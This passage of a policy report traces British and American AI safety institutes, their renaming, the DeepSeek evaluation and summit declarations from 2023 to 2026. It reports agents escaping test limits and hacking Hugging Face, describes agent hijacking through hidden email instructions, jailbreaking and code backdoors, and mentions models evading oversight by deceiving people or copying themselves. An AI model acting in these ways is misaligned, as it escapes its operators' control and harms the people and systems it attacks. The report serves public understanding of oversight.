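On 30 July 2025, less than six months after Munich, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A misaligned system could do harm with no enemy involved, so the fund suggests that "security" covered more than hostile states and criminals. In Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time. He warned that highly capable systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". Kyle supported the launch, saying it was crucial to ensure that the technology was "behaving in our interests".

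Researchers can apply to the fund for grants and computing power, and those who want to turn a solution into a business can seek venture capital. Grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*. Amazon Web Services gave £5 million in credits for the computing power. Other backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter sat on the advisory board. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, so Britain was not defying Washington by funding this work.

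In February 2026, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and Narayan announced more money at the AI Impact Summit in India, GovConExec reported. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, bringing the total to over £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and the institute planned a second round for later in the year.

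This is the best evidence that loss of control remained a priority under the new name, and probably became a higher one. But £27 million across 60 projects is only about £450,000 each, and a good part of it was not British public money. OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth. Three of the donors, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, build advanced AI, and the institute depends on such companies for access to the models it tests. They may well want the research for good reasons, but it would be awkward for the institute to publish something damaging about a company that was funding its grants and could withhold its next model.

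Onwurah raised a related worry in September 2026, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA, a public agency that funds speculative research, also backs the project. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on at the agency. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the government what assessment it had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

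Apart from the grants, the institute does its own research on loss of control. A ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, divides this research into work on capabilities that could help an AI system evade human control and work on propensity, or how inclined models are to act against what their developers and users intend. Both matter, because a model that could escape is much less worrying if it has no tendency to try, and a model that tries but lacks the skill gives its operators a chance to notice and correct it.

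### What the institute found

The institute's published work after the renaming was mostly about capabilities, and much of it was about hacking. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping untrained people succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. Kyle had told the Munich conference that models first reached doctoral level on chemistry and biology questions in 2024, so the institute was continuing work it had begun under its old name.

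The institute did publish some results from Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere. It compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two leading open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore be freely available within half a year, and a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

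In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports its argument that any estimate of a model's cyber risk depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. An attacker with a bigger budget than the testers could get more out of the same model. Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) reports that in October the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate frontier models during and after training.

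In a four-page letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. It said that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows more than fivefold at the second. The strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

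The letter then turned to loss of control. De Zoete and his director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, as quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear signs of AI improving itself without human direction might appear only after the process had begun. Although the institute was now named for security, its heads were warning the prime minister about the safety risk that had most worried the hosts at Bletchley Park.

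### How ministers spoke of the risk in 2026

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July 2026, took up the warning at once. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and that nations had to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and said he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. He wanted the group to agree on four "guardrails":

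- people keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves as a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the last of these is mainly about misuse. Burnham added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

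Events had pushed him in this direction. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks in November had outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. Several reports that summer and autumn had described AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, breaking into computers nobody had told them to attack. Onwurah wrote to Narayan that in July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. Such an incident is hard to classify under either "safety" or "security" alone, because the agents were out of their operators' control and were also carrying out a cyberattack.

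British ministers increasingly used both "safety" and "security". Narayan titled his October speech "Building a Safer, More Secure Britain". In it he said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that human beings had to stay in charge of machines. He also said the government had a duty to address social harms, and listed what he had done about them, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He called frontier AI a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power", a phrase that appears at the top of *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026). He told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

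This differs sharply from Kyle's dismissal of the doomsayers, but it is less of a reversal than it looks, because Kyle had also called loss of control catastrophic. In 2025 a minister mentioned the risk late in a speech mainly about economic opportunity and crime, and by the end of 2026 the prime minister was leading with it.

### The promised law

Narayan could tell companies to hold back a dangerous system, but he had no legal power to make them. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, no such bill had appeared. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, an MP asked for enforceable standards against extreme risks. The minister replied that regulators already covered AI where people use it, and pointed to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act. Neither the existing regulation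 nor the new powers gave the institute a right to test a model before its release.

Pressure grew in the autumn, when members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, known as a kill switch (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Narayan opposed a dedicated law, saying at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

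The legal half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law, as Breese noted. A developer who trains on copyrighted work without a licence risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. The argument also leaves out the main risk to Britain. American and Chinese companies build the most advanced models, and a rule that keeps them from training in Britain doesn't restrict what they train at home.

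Within weeks the government was seeking powers after all, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would explore using the bill and the wider rules against AI risks too, including loss of control. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes this as a modest step towards preventing repeats of AI-related cyber incidents, with details to be settled in later regulations and consultation with industry.

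In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that a new government clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refused. By her account, if an energy company used a model, for example, the developer could count as a critical supplier and so come under the bill. She complained that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate. She also feared that the rules would delay British access to new models, and noted that companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US. If she read the clause correctly, it would give the state the power over developers that the institute had lacked since 2023, though in a cyber security law and only for models that essential services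 rely on.

On 18 November, MPs on Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), subtitled "AI safety and security". It praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, make developers report incidents, and halt a release. It recommended several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

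The cyber bill was still before Parliament twelve days later, when Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI. His government promised one more amendment, a commitment to review whether the new rules should also cover its own services.

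## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025

### Two orders in January

Donald Trump changed American AI policy more than four months before his administration changed the institute's name. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order was the 59th item on the list, and Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it. He gave no reason specific to AI. In the preamble he attacked Biden's policies on diversity, the border and the climate, but he did not claim that the AI risks Biden had listed were unreal.

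Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he declared a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a complaint that Vance repeated in Paris the next month. Trump defined "artificial intelligence" in the order but not "ideological bias". The word "safe" appears only once, where he cites the title of Biden's order.

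Trump did not mention the institute, and revoking Biden's order did not abolish it, as Meyer pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). But its future was in doubt, because Trump told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan for AI. A good part of the institute's work was open to this review. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice inviting companies and researchers to work with the institute, had presented the whole project as serving the "priorities and taskings" of Biden's order.

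### An institute without a director

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in the post. She had reached the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models before release. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". NIST, the institute's parent agency, had no permanent director either. The administration left the institute's staff out of the delegation to the Paris summit the following week.

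On 19 February two news organisations reported that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary staff, usually people in their first year or two in a post. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the number at 497 and described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a figure of up to about 500, but noted that officials had not settled the final scope and reported only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". The plan would have removed roughly one in seven of NIST's 3,400 or so employees. The institute stood to lose a far larger share, because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

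The institute's defenders argued mainly from national security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the country would lose "the eyes and ears we need" to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological dangers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. None of the three mentioned discrimination or misinformation, though both had been part of the official programme a few months before. They may have chosen arguments they thought a Republican administration would listen to.

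The cuts were much smaller than either report had suggested. Axios (2025) confirmed that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handled subsidies for chip factories, and none were technical staff. The institute's testers therefore kept their jobs in that round, and "gutted" had been premature. The institute still had no director and no public assurance that it would continue.

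### Three terms leave a research agreement

About 280 companies, universities and other organisations eventually joined the institute's consortium, and each had to sign a research agreement. In early March NIST sent members a new version, which changed the terms on which outside researchers worked with the institute. Wired first reported the change, and two later accounts of it differ on an important point.

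Genevieve Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from a list of skills it expected members to bring. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that the scientists were instructed to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. That instruction would have limited what researchers could say they were working on, whereas Smith describes only an edit to a form. Smith's account fits the older documents better. NIST's 2023 notice asked members for expertise in one or more of 17 fields, and the list included all three terms, along with "trustworthy AI", red teaming and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Neither account reports that NIST removed these other fields.

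Even on the milder reading, NIST changed more than the vocabulary. The earlier agreement had encouraged members to work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in models, especially over gender, race, age and economic inequality. The new one prioritised "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows Trump's January order. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive had begun to reach NIST's own scientists as well as their partners. NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics, and Whitford reported tension over how the new priorities would affect its scientists' work on powerful models.

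Smith, who directs a research programme on responsible AI at Berkeley, objected that researchers can measure bias. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Compared with its replies to standard American and British English, its replies to the other varieties showed 9% lower comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. In another study, she and other colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Women appeared in 16% of the images, although they hold 43.9% of such jobs in the US.

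Vance had made the same kind of complaint in Paris about pictures of a black George Washington. In both cases, the images do not match the facts, and a tester could find the error by comparing them with the historical record or the employment statistics. A neutral policy on bias would cover both. NIST instead made "ideological bias" a priority and removed "AI fairness", the usual name for the research that had found women missing from the images.

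It is hard to tell whether the edit changed anyone's research. The news site FedScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST kept "Safety" in the consortium's name until 2026, about a year after the word was removed from the institute's name.

### Lutnick's statement

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He had hinted at his plans at his confirmation hearing, where he praised NIST's scientists and said that AI needed a "light-touch model" like the one NIST used in cybersecurity, with American standards that the rest of the world would choose to follow. This approach gave him little reason to close a body whose job was to write voluntary standards. He didn't need a vote in Congress to rename it because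 Congress had never established the institute in law.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick first alleged that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name a regulation or an act of censorship. The institute could not have been responsible for either, because it had no power to make rules and tested models only when developers agreed. The next month, the White House claimed only that Biden's order had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime.

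Lutnick may have been thinking of the wider Biden programme, including its guidance on misinformation, which Senator Ted Cruz had attacked in November. But Cruz had accused officials of hiding censorship behind "safety", which Lutnick changed to "national security". The change is odd because in his next sentence he promised that the center would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". He was objecting to how the last administration had used national security, while making it the main reason for the center's own work.

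#### Agreements and tests

The center was to be industry's main point of contact in the government. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute had already listed all three in 2024. Its national security taskforce had also covered nuclear and radiological dangers, which Lutnick left out, perhaps because much of that work is classified.

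The word "demonstrable" was new. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* had said in 2024 that the institute would test models for "potential and emerging risks". An official who took "demonstrable" strictly could stop the center from looking for any danger that had not yet shown up, and Lutnick did not mention loss of control. But testers can demonstrate many dangers in a laboratory before they occur elsewhere. They can give a model the means to copy itself to another computer and see whether it succeeds, just as they can ask it for help with a chemical weapon. The phrase "such as" also left the list of risks open. The wording therefore allowed the center to study loss of control without requiring it to.

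#### Foreign systems and foreign laws

The center would also assess what American and "adversary" AI systems could do, how widely people were adopting foreign ones, and who was ahead in the international competition. It would look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or triggers that make it misbehave. For example, a model might write sound computer code until it sees a certain phrase, then insert a flaw. Safety researchers worry about such covert behaviour whoever built the model, and it can arise without the developer intending it, but Lutnick told the center to look for it only in adversaries' systems.

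Finally, the center was to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The Biden administration had also wanted influence over the rules. Raimondo had said that societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" should write them, and the institute had talked to allies about fair terms for companies operating abroad, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick went further and made resisting other countries' laws one of the center's duties. That duty could conflict with the center's scientific work. If its scientists found a serious danger in an American model, a foreign government could cite their results to justify the kind of regulation the center was supposed to help prevent.

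#### What the center kept

The table compares the tasks in Lutnick's statement with those that the Commerce Department gave the institute in 2023 and 2024.

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by agreement with developers | "Potential and emerging risks" | "Demonstrable risks", mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Kept, with narrower wording |
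| Guidance and voluntary standards | Safety, security and testing | Security | Kept, with narrower wording |
| Work with other departments | Taskforce on national security risks | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Discrimination and privacy | Included | Not mentioned | Dropped |
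| Adversaries' AI systems | Not mentioned | Abilities, adoption, backdoors and influence | Added |
| Work with other governments | Network of AI safety institutes | Opposing regulation and leading on standards | Replaced |

Reporters disagreed on how much had changed. Nextgov called it a major change. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as "more or less the same" and noted that Trump had kept other Biden policies, such as the use of federal land for data centres. FedScoop was right about the technical core. Lutnick's list still had room for the institute's 2024 work on whether models could help with cyberattacks. But the list did not include labelling AI-generated images, and the institute's international work had a different purpose.

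House members of both parties had proposed a similar name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, in a 2024 bill, so the idea of leaving "safety" out of the title did not begin with the Trump administration. But the bill would have directed its center to help federal agencies reduce the risks of AI, a task that Lutnick's statement does not give the new center.

### Safety under other names in the AI Action Plan

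On 23 July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws and policies, is mostly about developing AI faster, using it more widely and building data centres. It also covers several of the dangers that governments had called safety problems in 2023, and gives CAISI a part in dealing with some of them.

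The section on "interpretability, control, and robustness" comes closest to the older agenda, because it proposes much the same research that a safety researcher worried about loss of control would ask for. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on methods for understanding models, systems for controlling them, and resistance to deliberate attack.

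But the plan gives a different reason, which is reliability. If nobody can predict what a system will do, the military cannot trust it where lives are at stake, and the US will not get its full benefit. This reason applies to a targeting system that misreads an image, but less clearly to a system that understands its instructions and works against them. The same research could help with both problems, so the difference may not matter much in the laboratory. It would matter to an official choosing which projects to fund, because the plan gives a reason to fund only work on the first.

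Other dangers appear under "national security". In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section in which the White House accepted that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks. "May" and "novel" cover much more than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" had seven weeks earlier, because they include risks that nobody can demonstrate yet. The White House's web page for the *AI Action Plan* puts the headings on evaluating these risks and on biosecurity under international competition, after export controls and Chinese influence.

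The plan's section on measuring models used "evaluations" in place of "safety testing". The White House described evaluations as a way to establish "reliability and performance". It asked CAISI to help write guidelines so that federal agencies could test the systems they use, and to hold meetings on the subject at least twice a year. It also said that, over time, regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This is a notable concession from an administration so hostile to regulation, although the plan includes no date or named regulator for it.

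One sentence in this part seems to be an edited version of one in NIST's 2023 notice, where NIST wrote that its consortium would find techniques and measures to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The White House described the consortium in nearly the same words but ended the sentence at "the development of AI", keeping the method and removing the description of the kind of AI it was meant to produce.

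#### Social harms in the plan

The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to assess their AI systems. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. NIST had covered these in separate guidance on generative AI, so the White House may have confused the two documents, or it may have wanted to send a message about the subject and not checked the text.

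The administration still acted against bias, as it understood the term. Federal agencies were to buy language models only from developers who kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", the same day. This was stricter than anything the AI Safety Institute had been able to do about bias, because the institute could only publish voluntary guidance, while a developer that failed the new test could lose government contracts.

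The plan also devotes a section to job loss. Vance had told the Paris summit that AI would never replace human beings, but the White House now proposed a research hub to study AI's effect on work, and funding to retrain people "impacted by AI-related job displacement". The plan also includes safeguards against deepfakes, although in June Lutnick had left authenticating AI content out of the center's tasks. The administration had kept both concerns from the old list of social harms but stopped treating them as part of AI safety.

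### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's most prominent publication of 2025, a study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on 30 September, came out of this plan. The study was much broader than the White House's instruction to examine Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". "Alignment" here means agreement with a party line, unlike its meaning in alignment research.

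NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

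The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The staff also found one American model that performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model for 35% less on average, across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini. This shows that buyers had a cheaper American choice, but not that American models were cheaper in general. The comparison was also soon out of date. When the center examined DeepSeek's V4 in 2026, NIST reported that V4 was cheaper than models of similar ability.

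The differences were larger in the security tests, one of which covered agent hijacking. If a user asks an AI agent to sort through a mailbox, an attacker can send an email containing hidden instructions, and a weak agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. The center's staff had published work on how to test for hijacking before they studied DeepSeek, and NIST later called it a key area of focus.

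The other security test was for jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American and British institutes had run a similar test of safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and called it safety work, but Lutnick's center presented its result as a matter of security. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), published by TechRepublic, still reported that the models had struggled on "safety, accuracy, and security".

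The difference between 94% and 8% is too large for the choice of benchmark to explain. The figure is most useful to a company that wants to build a product on the model and needs it to refuse dangerous requests from the public. It matters less for skilled criminals, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and they can download an open model and remove its refusals, however strong those were.

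The center also tested the models on politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives as the American models. This was in effect a test for misinformation, two months after the White House had told NIST to remove that word from its framework. Measuring how often a model repeats a foreign government's falsehoods is useful, but officials who had said that such judgements lead to censorship were now making them about Chinese models.

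Lutnick claimed more than the study supports when he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The findings on hijacking and jailbreaking support a warning about DeepSeek, but they do not cover any other foreign developer. They also show only that the American models resisted these attacks far better, not that they were safe. NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so many developers either did not know about the weaknesses or thought the models worth using anyway.

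CAISI could examine DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them, but it needed developers' consent to examine unreleased American models. Kelly's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the template for this, and Lutnick promised more voluntary agreements like them. Meyer reported that Google, Apple and Meta had also signed up to help the institute with standards and guidelines, but that Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. The new name gave the center no new power over companies that preferred not to take part.

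## What other governments and international bodies call it, 2025 to 2026

By June 2025 neither the British nor the US government had an institute with "safety" in its name. Most other governments kept using the word domestically but used it less and less in joint texts. They left it out of their February 2026 declaration, though a smaller group of them used it again that November.

### Four summit declarations

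The table counts four words in the English text of each AI summit's main declaration, leaving out titles and compounds such as "cybersecurity".

| Declaration | Endorsers | "safe" | "safety" | "secure" | "security" | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 (in "food security") | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological risks, disinformation, deceptive content |
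| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 11 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | None in particular |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Harm to information integrity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments separated deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and warned that either could cause catastrophic harm. They also wanted action on fairness, bias and privacy, but listed these beside "safety" as separate items. Their use of the word was therefore narrower than the definition British ministers gave their new institute that month, which covered almost any harm.

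The leaders who met in Seoul named no particular danger and made safety one of three "interrelated goals", with innovation and inclusivity. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement, which appears with the leaders' text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join them. The ministers were more specific about extreme risks than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to define the point at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. They used the phrase "safety and security" four times, nine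 months before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute.

The Paris statement does not mention those proposals. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada uses "safety" four times, twice in reference to the earlier summits. The only risk the signatories named was to "information integrity", roughly what the Bletchley signatories called disinformation.

The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, so the raw counts exaggerate the fall between 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for length would not change the zeros for New Delhi.

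### The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier summits had stressed frontier risks and safety guardrails, while India put economic development and social inclusion first. That description fits Bletchley but is less accurate for Paris, where the French hosts had already made those risks a minor topic. India had a reasonable case for its priorities, since a government whose citizens can barely get access to AI may well worry more about access than about losing control of the technology.

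The copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The Week counted 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. Governments that agree on little else could sign because the text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, requires almost nothing of them.

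The declaration's closest passage to one on safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the endorsers recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not define security or name any threats to it. The word "risk" does not appear in the declaration.

The Indian organisers had called this theme "Safe and Trusted AI" and another "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" on the summit's website. The declaration changed "Safe" to "Secure" and "Inclusion" to "Access". Both changes already appear in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft that officials in Brussels sent to EU governments eight days before the summit, so they did not come from last-minute bargaining in New Delhi. The draft does not show who asked for them. But American officials had reportedly objected in Paris to references to inclusivity, diversity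 and the UN, and the New Delhi text contains none of these, so its drafters seem to have wanted Washington to sign.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. The government refused to sign the Paris statement because it found the text inadequate on global governance and national security. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is weaker on global governance and doesn't address national security either. Ministers probably had reasons beyond those they gave in 2025. The American position changed between the two summits, and a wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions.

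### The network drops the word and most institutes keep it

On 8 December 2025, ten weeks before the New Delhi summit, the international network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that members had agreed on the new name at a meeting in San Diego, and that it marked a new focus reflecting "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Britain became the network's coordinator. Its members were still the ten founders, including the US, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

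In their original *Mission Statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes), the members wanted to encourage a "general understanding of and approach to AI safety globally". "Measurement" and "evaluation" describe the testing of models without giving a reason for it, as "safety" did. A laboratory can measure how easily a model helps with a weapon or how well it writes code. The old name also posed a practical difficulty, because the network's first chair and its new coordinator would have been leading a group of "AI Safety Institutes" when neither still had an institute with that name.

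The technical work suits either name. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations (tests that a computer runs and scores). Anyone testing for dangerous abilities needs such methods, but members now justified the work differently. The British institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* said that shared methods would "build trust and support confident adoption". Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, written after a later meeting in Seoul, made the same argument.

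Most members of the network did not follow Britain and the United States in dropping "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore still had AI safety institutes when the network changed its name, as did India, which is not a member. Australia had announced a new one two weeks earlier. The Canadian and American bodies share the abbreviation CAISI, but the S stands for "Safety" in the Canadian name and "Standards" in the American one.

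Most of these institutes are small and advisory. Japan's writes guides to evaluating and red-teaming models, Singapore's is based at a university research centre, and Canada's funds academic research alongside government projects. India's spreads its projects over several universities and covers bias and privacy, so "safety" there keeps much of the broad meaning it had in 2023. None of these governments seems to have changed its institute's tasks as Kyle and Howard Lutnick changed theirs. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gave the country's institute a basis in law, which the American one never had.

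### Laws and codes that kept "safety"

Legislators must be more exact than diplomats because companies need to know what the rules require. Several legislators kept using "safety" after 2024, usually for a short list of severe dangers.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its three chapters, "Safety and Security", applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must assess four risks in particular:

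- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

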